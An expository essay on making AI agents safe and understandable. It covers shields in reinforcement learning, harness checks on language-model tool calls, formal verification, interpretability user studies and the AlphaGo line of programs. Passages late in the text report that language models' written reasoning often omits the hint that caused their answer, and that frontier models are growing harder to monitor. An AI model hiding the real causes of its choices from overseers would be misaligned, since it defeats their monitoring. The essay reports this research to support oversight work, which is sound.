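Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, let a program work this out. The designers start by writing a safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". For a 100-litre water tank, part of the rule is

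G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

The rest requires the inflow valve to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The method handles only rules whose violation shows up after a finite number of steps, such as "the tank never overflows." It can't handle "the tank is eventually full," because a tank that isn't full yet might still fill later.

The designers then write an abstract model of the world that covers only what matters to the rule. In the tank's model, up to one litre flows out each second, and between one and two litres flow in while the valve is open. The model omits the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn. The model can be coarse, but it has to allow everything the real tank can do.

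A program then treats the problem as a game. The agent picks actions, the world picks any outcome that the model allows, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The program starts with W₀, the set of all states that do not break the rule, and repeatedly removes states in which the agent cannot be sure of staying in the set:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action keeps every possible next state in Wₖ}

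When no more states drop out, the agent can stay in the remaining set, W, forever. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is in W. For the tank, the shield will not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and six litres could flow in during that time, raising the level from 94 litres to the limit of 100.

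A mail robot on a floor with six squares makes a smaller example.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | Ramp | Stairwell |

A railing runs between the rows, so the robot can cross only between A and D. Anything on the ramp rolls into the stairwell, whatever its motors do. The rule is G(not in the stairwell).

W₀ contains every square except the stairwell. The first pass removes the ramp, because every action there ends in the stairwell. The second pass keeps D, because the robot can still go north to A, and it also keeps the squares in the upper row. W is therefore A, B, C and D. The only action that leads out of W is moving east from D, so the shield removes that action and allows all the others. A Soar rule that rejected only moves into the stairwell would have let the robot onto the ramp.

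Designers can place a shield before or after the agent's choice. Before the choice, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which at D contains only "north". After the choice, the shield passes on any safe action and replaces an unsafe one, so "east" at D becomes "north". The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one.

If the shield corrects the agent after it chooses an action, for example by replacing "east" with "north", the designer must decide what feedback the agent gets. A penalty for choosing "east" may teach the agent to avoid it, but this isn't guaranteed. If the agent instead receives the reward that followed from going north, it has no reason to avoid "east". In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

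Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in every test and often learned faster. In one grid world, the shielded agent reached the highest reward, but an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never did.

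### The guarantee and its conditions

The agent starts in W, and every action the shield allows keeps it in W, so it never reaches a state that breaks the rule. It also never runs out of allowed actions, because every state in W has at least one. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among them, so the same shield works for a table of learned values, a large neural network or a random number generator.

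The proof depends on the model including every transition that can happen. Suppose a cleaner takes away the railing and the robot drifts from B onto the ramp. The model had no such transition, so the shield did not block the move that led to it. The guarantee also ends at that point, because in the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, the agent wins as soon as the world departs from the model, and the shield may then allow anything.

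More data cannot completely solve this problem. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note that sampling alone cannot prove that a transition never happens. If a robot passes the railing 1,000 times without drifting, the 95% confidence interval they use still allows a drift probability of up to 0.37% per trip. A common workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every real transition. Enough samples can then rule out an unseen transition with high confidence, but the designers need a reason beyond the samples to believe in that minimum.

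The sensors also have to report the relevant facts correctly. If a vision system fails to recognise the ramp on one approach in 1,000, and the robot approaches it 20 times a day, the shield will have false information about once every 50 days. The Seaquest experiment did not test this, because the shield got the submarine's depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the learning agent received only the screen image.

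Finally, the rule has to describe the harm people want to prevent. A proof that a robot never enters the stairwell is still valid if the robot parks across a fire exit.

### Shields that accept some risk

The kind of shield described so far blocks any movement that has some chance of ending badly, which on a slippery floor is almost all of them. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tried such a shield on a small grid with slippery squares and a pit. It allowed only 2% of the actions of an agent trained purely for reward.

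A probabilistic shield allows a limited risk, such as a 10% chance of ever reaching the pit. The usual version, a δ-shield, blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest alternative. But it checks each action separately, and small risks add up. A robot that takes two shortcuts, each with an 8% chance of a fall, has a 15.4% chance of falling (1 − 0.92²). In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, one δ-shield allowed every action, and the agent reached a bad state 47.9% of the time.

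Heck and colleagues also proved that no shield can guarantee such a limit and still allow every policy that respects it. Suppose a lift takes a robot to the first or second floor with equal probability, each floor has a shortcut that always wrecks the robot, and the limit on the chance of a wreck is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut only on the first floor, or only on the second, is within the limit. A policy that takes the shortcut on whichever floor it reaches always wrecks the robot. When the robot is on the first floor, the shield cannot observe what it would have done on the second, so it can guarantee the limit only by forbidding at least one of the two acceptable policies.

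Their solution is to start with the strictest shield and add permissions one at a time, checking that the total risk stays within the limit. On the slippery grid, with a limit of 10%, a shield built this way during use allowed 20.4% of the same agent's actions. With a limit of 20%, it allowed 93.6%, and the actual risk was 12.5%. The main drawback is that a permissive shield may need a very large record of past situations and choices. The largest grid tested had only 21 by 15 squares.

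To build these shields, designers need to know the probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead estimate them from samples, put an interval around each estimate, and build a shield that is safe for the worst values in the intervals. The guarantee holds if the intervals contain the true probabilities. In their experiments, shields built from the estimates alone often broke the safety limit when data were scarce. Shields built with intervals stayed within the limit, but the agents earned less reward until there were more samples, and in one version of Pac-Man there was at first too little data to build such a shield. The team collected up to 20,000 samples for each combination of situation and action, which is practical in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

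### Checks on language-model agents

A language-model agent usually acts through tools, such as a function that cancels an airline ticket. The harness can check each call before running it, so a shield may be only a few lines of code. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking that the person asking to cancel a ticket owns it.

They added such checks to agents in three tests, which covered airline bookings, a car's voice assistant and medical records. The agents' instructions contained the full rules whether or not the checks were in place. The table includes only violations of rules that the checks can enforce.

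| Test and model | Runs with violations, no checks | Success, no checks | Success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the program refuses every call that breaks one of these rules. Without them, the medical agent broke the rules in 62% of runs when simulated users tried to trick it. More surprisingly, the checks did not reduce success. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refused call helps because the error message explains what was wrong, so the agent can try something else. The gains in the car and medical tests were statistically significant, but those in the airline test, which had only 50 tasks, were not.

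This is good evidence that simple checks don't have to make an agent less useful, at least in narrow jobs with well-chosen rules. But *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey from 2026, warns that stricter policies may block unusual but harmless cases. Both models in the experiment are also old by late 2026 standards, and the fall from 52% to 20% between them suggests that newer models would break fewer rules without checks.

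*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out the limits of such checks mathematically. A program that allows or blocks each call can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, because it can keep a running total, but it cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The program can't reverse a payment that has gone through, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed it.

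Other rules depend on meaning. To enforce "never email personal information to an unapproved address", the system must recognise personal information, usually with another neural network. Designers can make this network stricter, but it will then block more harmless calls. If it wrongly blocks 5% of them, independently, a job with 20 harmless calls finishes without interruption only 36% of the time. Ray shows that designers can still obtain a statistical guarantee on missed violations, though sometimes only by blocking everything. The guarantee also holds only if future violations resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can break this condition by rewording a message.

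### Proofs about cognitive models

A shield does not examine the agent's reasoning. Model checking, a method from software engineering, can examine it by exploring every state a program can reach. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) prepares models in ACT-R and Soar for this kind of analysis, using the Common Model as a shared description.

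Researchers translated three small tasks by hand into the language of the model checker nuXmv. In the first, an agent eats if it is hungry and drinks if it is thirsty. In the second, it recalls which person was in which place, and in the third, it solves a water-jug puzzle. They wanted to prove that each model finishes its task and always stops.

The team did not run the model checker, however, so the paper proves neither property. It shows that these models can be translated into a suitable form, though the researchers found the translation tedious and prone to error. A proof would add little for the hungry agent, which has only four combinations of hunger and thirst and needs at most two actions. It would be more useful for the ACT-R version of the jug task, which can loop.

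The translation also left out utility learning, activation, random variation in recall and Soar's chunking, which are most of what makes these agents hybrids. In the ACT-R model, eating comes before drinking because the rule for eating has a higher utility. A proof that assumed this order would no longer apply if learning changed the utilities.

Earlier projects went further. Ganeriwala and colleagues describe 2019 work in which Vincent Langenfeld's team translated ACT-R models into timed automata (state machines with clocks) and automatically checked them for faults such as deadlocks. Another project, which included some of the 2026 team, automatically translated a Soar agent, including its reinforcement learning, for the model checker nuXmv.

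### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can also prove properties of a purely learned agent without adding a shield. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a robot's network has one such unit, h = max(0, 2x − y), and sets the speed to 0.1 + 0.5h metres per second. If the sensor readings x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, so h lies between 0 and 2 and the speed never exceeds 1.1 metres per second. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do.

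In larger networks these ranges become too wide to be useful. If a second unit k computes the same thing as h, then h − k is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two ranges separately gives a range from −2 to 2. An exact method has to consider whether each unit is on or off, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size by ruling out most combinations without trying them. Language models have billions of connections, which makes them far too large for exact methods of this kind.

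The property also has to be stated in terms of the network's inputs. "If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, do not issue a warning" works because distance and speed are inputs. But if a network receives camera images, researchers cannot prove that it follows the rule "If there is a stairwell ahead, stop", because nobody can list the images that show a stairwell. They often settle for proving that small changes to particular images do not change the output.

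A proof about a network applies only to the version that was verified, so engineers have to repeat it after every round of training, whereas a shield's proof still holds after retraining. In 2024, Davide Corsi and colleagues combined the two methods by using network verification to find the inputs for which a trained agent might act unsafely, and switching on a shield only for those inputs.

### Whether anyone can write the rule

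Critics can accept the proofs and still object that people must do the hardest work, which for an open-ended task is defining harm and describing how the world behaves. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of shielding is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe. Models also grow quickly. The water tank's game had 602 states, but ten robots with 1,000 possible positions each have 10³⁰ combinations. Marra and colleagues add that reasoning further ahead can greatly increase the computation.

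Hong and colleagues found strong evidence that stating the rules is difficult. They reviewed 80 tests of safety and security for language-model agents, and 61% gave the agent no rules. Another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". None of the 55 tests of general-purpose agents had checkable rules that applied across tasks. When the researchers tried to work out rules from the answers that some tests counted as correct, they found contradictions. In one test, the correct response was to refuse a question about whether a sales lead was qualified, but to answer a nearly identical question in another task.

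Rules can enforce more of what is required when an agent's job is narrow. In the airline, car and medical tests, Hong and colleagues judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%, and all but five of these needed only simple checks. A language model wrote the medical requirements, so they may not be typical of a real hospital. The other 33 requirements concerned things like tone, invented facts and common sense. One was not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but this would turn away people who ask for their money back instead.

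Even a narrow guarantee can matter a lot when an agent acts often. If a model breaks a refund rule once in 10,000 requests, a company that handles 100,000 requests a day will pay ten improper refunds daily. A check on the refund tool can stop all of them if the records it uses are correct, and it doesn't prevent the model from improving at everything else. The check is much less useful if the agent can also run arbitrary commands on the company's computers, because the agent may then be able to issue refunds without the tool. Designers who want the guarantee therefore have to restrict what the agent can access, which is easier for an airline's booking assistant than for a general-purpose programming agent.

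## Studies of whether people understand rule-based agents better

When a rule-based agent does something unexpected, a programmer can look at its trace, which records the rules that fired and what each one did. Suppose a mail robot built in Soar leaves the mailroom at 12:15 with a parcel for room 12. Its trace might contain these entries.

| Rule that fired | Effect |
|---|---|
| If the robot has a parcel, propose every exit | Proposed the lobby, the east corridor and the stairwell |
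| If an exit leads to a stairwell, reject it | Removed the stairwell |
| If it is lunchtime, score the lobby | Gave the lobby −100 |
| If the east corridor is open, score it | Gave the east corridor −90 |

The robot then took the east corridor. The trace is guaranteed to be faithful because the rules it lists produced the choice. The programmer can also use it to find what to change. If the robot should have considered the stairwell, the second rule is the one to edit.

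A complete trace also has to record the random draw. At a temperature of 5 with these scores, the robot takes the east corridor on 88% of trips. On the other 12%, the same four rules fire, but the robot goes through the lobby purely by chance.

The trace shows the lobby's score of −100 but not how the robot arrived at it. Suppose the robot learns from trip times in seconds, with a step size of 0.1. If the lobby takes 100 seconds to cross every lunchtime, its value settles at −100. If it usually takes 60 seconds but the robot has just been stuck there for 460, the value is −60 + 0.1 × (−460 + 60), which is also −100. A supervisor would want to know which of these happened, since a daily crowd calls for a different remedy from a single accident, so the designers would have to keep the trip records as well as the score.

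### What MYCIN's rules left out

Work on MYCIN, a medical program built at Stanford in the 1970s, showed that a faithful trace is not necessarily a good explanation. MYCIN helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose antibiotics. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain itself, which is why MYCIN's builders wanted it to do so.

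When MYCIN asked a question, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule that depended on the answer. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The first WHY brings up a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. The second brings up a rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. The third shows the doctor how the question bears on the diagnosis, since in a case of bacterial meningitis, steroids would be evidence for *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria.

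Clancey found how much the same rules left out when he tried to use them to teach medical students. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight but does not give the reason, which is that the drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A student who knows only the rule can apply it but cannot judge whether to break it for a child with a dangerous infection that no other available drug would treat.

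MYCIN also had no record of why it asked its questions in a particular order. It tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers depended only on when someone had entered the rules. It would therefore ask about alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543), and a student who copied this order would be learning a sequence that had no medical reason behind it. The order of conditions within a rule often did reflect a doctor's strategy, but the program had no record of that strategy either.

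Even MYCIN's hand-written numbers were hard to interpret. Rule 543 gives *E. coli* a certainty of 0.4. According to Clancey, these figures generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. A doctor who read 0.4 as a 40% chance would misunderstand the rule, even though the trace reported the number correctly.

Clancey proposed storing the missing strategy and medical reasons alongside the rules. This is hard because, as he found, doctors very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey describes such justifications as design rationales that people supply afterwards. They help later programmers interpret and improve a rule, but they do not prove it correct.

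A trace can also contain false information about the world. Leung and colleagues discuss this problem for language models that plan with goal graphs. If the model wrongly marks a requirement as satisfied, the record will accurately reflect the agent's beliefs, but someone who checks it will see an orderly sequence of steps with no sign of trouble. They consider this silent error the most dangerous runtime failure for such a system.

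### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, on whether people benefit from seeing how a system works. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. A linear regression is neither an agent nor a set of rules, but it is one of the easiest models to read.

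Some people used a model that priced apartments from two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others used one with eight. Within each group, some saw the formula and others saw only its output. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments that both models gave the same rounded price, so differences in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

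In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what price the model would give. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, since on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people adjusting its prices.

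The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, making it much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

The third experiment suggested a reason. This time 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a model price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved half the distance and scores 0.5. The average score was about the same for the simple visible model as for the complex hidden one.

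In the final experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the price, but seeing the formula made no significant difference among those who were warned. This fits the idea that the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment itself.

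The experiments are good evidence against showing every user the full workings of a system by default. In the first two, people who saw the complete eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model's output, and a long rule trace is probably more like that formula than like the short one. But the participants were members of the public estimating about a dozen prices, and a developer looking for faults has more time and a different purpose. The researchers could see from the formula that the model put too much weight on bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments.

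### Checking whether a rule does its job

A proof that an agent obeys a rule has little value if the rule permits something its writers wanted to prevent. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can notice such flaws. STL stands for signal temporal logic, which resembles the logic that designers use for shields but can also express time limits such as "within ten seconds".

The 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of constraints on the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, at least one such plan could lose, or no plan could meet them. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers.

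On average, people were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the possible cases were valid, so someone who approved everything would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about valid constraints but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. People can easily make the same error with a mail robot. A requirement to deliver every parcel within ten minutes may seem adequate to someone who pictures the robot taking the east corridor, but the robot could also meet it by speeding through a crowded lobby.

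Neither translating the formulas into English nor presenting them as decision trees significantly improved accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but the 13 participants most familiar with it were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. In a follow-up with the same short title, *STL* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to improve performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. Accuracy averaged 65% and did not differ significantly between people who received this training, people who also received feedback, and people who received neither.

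People had difficulty working out everything that a combination of constraints would allow, even though the constraints had only 17 to 49 symbols, far fewer than most mobile robots would need. These results do not show that people misread a single prohibition such as "never enter a stairwell". Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this kind of logic was readable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

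### Recent studies of agents

Studies since 2025 have tested explanations of agents more directly, but most have been small. The most encouraging results are in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which reports user studies with 20 and 21 people. Participants received explanations of how teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning behaved. When a task failed, for example, the explanation listed the conditions the agents had not met, and participants used that list to predict what would happen on a second map. With these explanations, participants answered significantly more questions correctly than with a baseline that described each agent separately, across all three types of question.

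The agents in these studies had learned policies, so people can benefit from an explanation that lists conditions even when the agent contains no such rules. But somebody then has to check that the conditions match what the agent does, whereas the conditions in a rule-based agent's trace are the ones it used.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) shows that a simple model can agree with the neural network it copies most of the time and still differ in the situations that matter. The researchers trained neural networks to play games, then fitted simpler models to the networks' choices. In a game about landing a spacecraft, a decision tree chose the same action as one network in 78% of situations but earned only 45.6% of its score. A different simple model agreed with the network in only 73% of situations but earned 198.4% of its score.

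Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man would choose in four situations. One path through the tree goes right because feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, then left because feature 7 is 0, which is below 1.97, and ends at action 7 because feature 11 is 11.71, which is below 20.08. A neural network produced these unnamed features from the screen. A perfect score would show only that people can follow the tree, because they could get every answer right without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man was chasing a pellet or escaping from a ghost.

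People seem to look for purposes when they explain behaviour. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), 39 people learned to predict how robots would act. Asking them to explain the behaviour to themselves, or showing them examples with errors, did not significantly improve their results on immediate or later tests. Their written explanations most often mentioned features of the surroundings, the costs of those features and the trade-offs between them. People might therefore find a learned value natural to use if designers tie it to something recognisable, such as the extra seconds a crowd adds to a trip.

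Other studies collect only opinions. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), 12 people read two explanations. For each explanation, 75% said it made sense on first reading. Such ratings are useful for catching confusing sentences but are weak evidence of whether readers could predict the agent's behavior. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) notes that the effects of explanations vary between studies and can even run counter to objective performance.

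### How a decision tree exposed a fault in Pong

The best case for readable structure comes from developers looking for a fault. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes game-playing agents that make decisions in stages. The agent first receives a list of objects, such as the ball and the two paddles in Pong. Fixed functions then calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed, and a decision tree uses these relations to choose an action. The researchers trained a small neural network on the relations and converted it into the tree. In nine Atari games, these agents did at least as well as deep networks that worked directly from the screen.

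Delfosse and colleagues inspected the decision tree of a successful Pong agent and found that the agent relied on the vertical distance between its paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The shortcut worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's was above 99%.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of both the readable agent and the deep networks fell to the level of random play. Researchers had previously examined such networks with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output. These had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The maps showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not that the agent was using it as a substitute for the ball.

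Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects, so the agent could not base its choices on the opponent. The resulting agent could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent.

This is strong evidence that readable structure can help an expert find and fix a fault that other methods have missed. The structure did not stop the agent from learning the same shortcut as the networks, but the researchers could see from it which test to run. Anyone could have hidden the opponent from an ordinary neural network, but they would first have needed a reason to suspect the paddle.

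The conditions were also favourable, because the program read the objects from the game's memory almost perfectly and people had chosen the relations in advance. The researchers acknowledge that their concepts did not cover the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers were also experts inspecting their own system, so the case does not show that an ordinary user would have found the fault.

The tests on simplified Atari games that exposed shortcuts in deep agents also included agents with readable concepts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report that these agents lost the least performance, though they still lost 20%. IMPALA, a purely neural agent, still scored above expert human level on average after the simplifications. The smaller loss suggests that agents with readable concepts relied less on shortcuts, but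 it does not mean that they scored higher.

### What people can learn from a neural network

A purely learned agent has no list of rules to read, but if it is a language model, people can read the reasoning it writes before it answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning includes what caused the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint led the model to switch to the hinted answer. The reasoning usually left out this cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

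Both models were old by late 2026, and the test was severe because a model can use a hint without writing out any steps. Written reasoning may be more reliable on problems that a model can solve only by writing out its steps. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

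Researchers can also examine the activity inside a network. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable, contrary to the long-standing view that single neurons are hard to interpret because each one mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity count separately. Anthropic researchers reported in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

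These findings make the parts of a network easier to label, but a decision depends on many parts together. If a decision involved 50 neurons, and each independently had a 90% chance of having one main function, the chance that all 50 did would be about 0.5%. Even if every neuron had a clear label, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce the decision.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and it moved its attention to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team had made more progress with tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring. It did not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

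Interpretability methods like these can be tested on a model whose decision rule is already known. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to make choices according to randomly generated decision trees. A tree might use up to four of ten facts about a car to determine whether to buy it. Researchers can then compare the facts an interpretability method finds with those the tree uses. *Pando* cautions that a model trained on a tree does not necessarily contain that tree, so the comparison can't test whether a method finds the right mechanism, only whether it finds the right facts.

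### Comparing the two on faithfulness and usefulness

Explicit rules are a more faithful explanation only of the decisions they make, so the share of an agent's decisions made by rules can matter more than how readable the rules are. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) describes an agent for the submarine game Seaquest in which two to four rules choose among skills, and neural networks carry out the skills. NUDGE, which chooses every action by rules, needs 16 rules and checks an average of 23.56 conditions per decision, compared with 2.5 to 3 for the newer agent.

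By these measures the newer agent is much easier to read, but part of the improvement comes from moving decisions into networks that nobody can read. A reader may be able to tell from the rules why the submarine surfaced too early, but if it steers into an enemy while carrying out the right skill, the trace will show only that the skill was active.

A language model inside a harness divides in a similar way. The harness can log every tool call, which gives a faithful record of what the agent did but not of why the model chose to do it. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a method that organises such a log into a structured report, then writes a short explanation from the report. Human judges and language models both rated these explanations as more faithful and more complete than those from a language model that was given only the log and asked to explain it.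 The ratings concern faithfulness to the log, so they do not show that either kind of explanation captures the model's reasons.

There is much less evidence on usefulness for either side. None of these studies tested people on the same task with a rule-based agent's trace and with the best available explanation of a neural agent. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites earlier user studies that found decision trees easier to interpret than linear formulas or neural networks. It says such studies are expensive and proposes measuring a policy's running time and memory use instead. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts a tree's end points, but acknowledges that controlled user studies are still necessary.

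Measures of size cannot replace those studies. The two-feature formula for apartment prices was the smallest and clearest model in its experiment, and people predicted its outputs best, yet seeing the formula made them worse at catching a large mistake. A better test would plant the same faults in a rule-based agent and a neural one, give developers equal time with each, and count how many faults they find and repair. It would also need faults outside the rules, such as a vision system that misses a ramp, because otherwise it would test only the part of the hybrid that people can read.

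## The record in games and mathematics

The clearest historical evidence for the claim that learning overtakes hand-built knowledge comes from Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a winning program that used human knowledge, then removed that knowledge in stages and published the effect on playing strength.

| Program | Learned from | Rules inside the search | Strength in Go |
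|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | Given | 3,739 Elo |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games, then self-play | Given | 4,858 Elo |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play | Given | 5,185 Elo |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Self-play | Given | Beat a three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero (2019) | Self-play | Learned | Slightly above AlphaZero |

Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning. All five programs search ahead through possible moves.

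### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Programmers had written strong chess programs by hand, but nobody found successful hand-written heuristics for Go, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used neural networks instead in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A policy network suggested moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. The policy network first learned to imitate human players from 30 million positions. The paper reports that it predicted 57.0% of expert moves when given hand-designed features of the position, and 55.7% when given only the board and the recent moves. In March 2016 a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

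The search explores a tree of possible continuations many times before each move. At every position s in the tree, it follows the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, and P is the policy network's probability for the move. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A 31 times and move B 5 times. A has a probability of 0.8 and an average value of 0.50, which gives a score of 0.65. B has a probability of 0.2 and an average value of 0.48, which gives a score of 0.68, so the search tries B next. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most.

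*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and saw no human games. Its single network learned from its own searches. Early in a game, if the network gave a move 30% but the search spent 900 of its 1,600 tries on it, training moved the network's probability towards 56%. The improved network then made later searches better. DeepMind also removed the hand-designed features and the "rollouts", the fast, random games that other programs used to predict the winner (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Unlike every earlier program, AlphaGo Zero had no rule against filling in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive.

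AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, but the ratings suggest that human knowledge had held the program back less than people often infer from that score. AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and type of network as Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features and rollouts, was already 1,119 points stronger than Lee. Zero was another 327 points stronger, so less than a quarter of the total gain came with the removal of human knowledge. In separate tests, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

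There is better evidence that human examples can limit a program. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero by self-play and trained a second network of the same design to imitate human experts. The second network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, even though the second network remained better at predicting experts' moves. But AlphaGo Zero learned some simple things only late in training, such as "ladders", capturing sequences that beginners learn in their first lessons.

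Removing the search weakened play far more than keeping the human knowledge did. AlphaGo Zero's network, choosing moves without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. DeepMind still supplied the exact rules, a scoring method, the grid layout of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing.

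### AlphaZero and MuZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its program, AlphaZero, no longer used rotations and reflections of the board, which would be wrong in chess because pawns move only forwards. It still used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move and to recognise the end of a game.

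In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, which assessed king safety, pawn structure and similar features using measures its programmers had designed by hand. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It trained for only nine hours, but in that time 5,000 specialised chips generated 44 million games.

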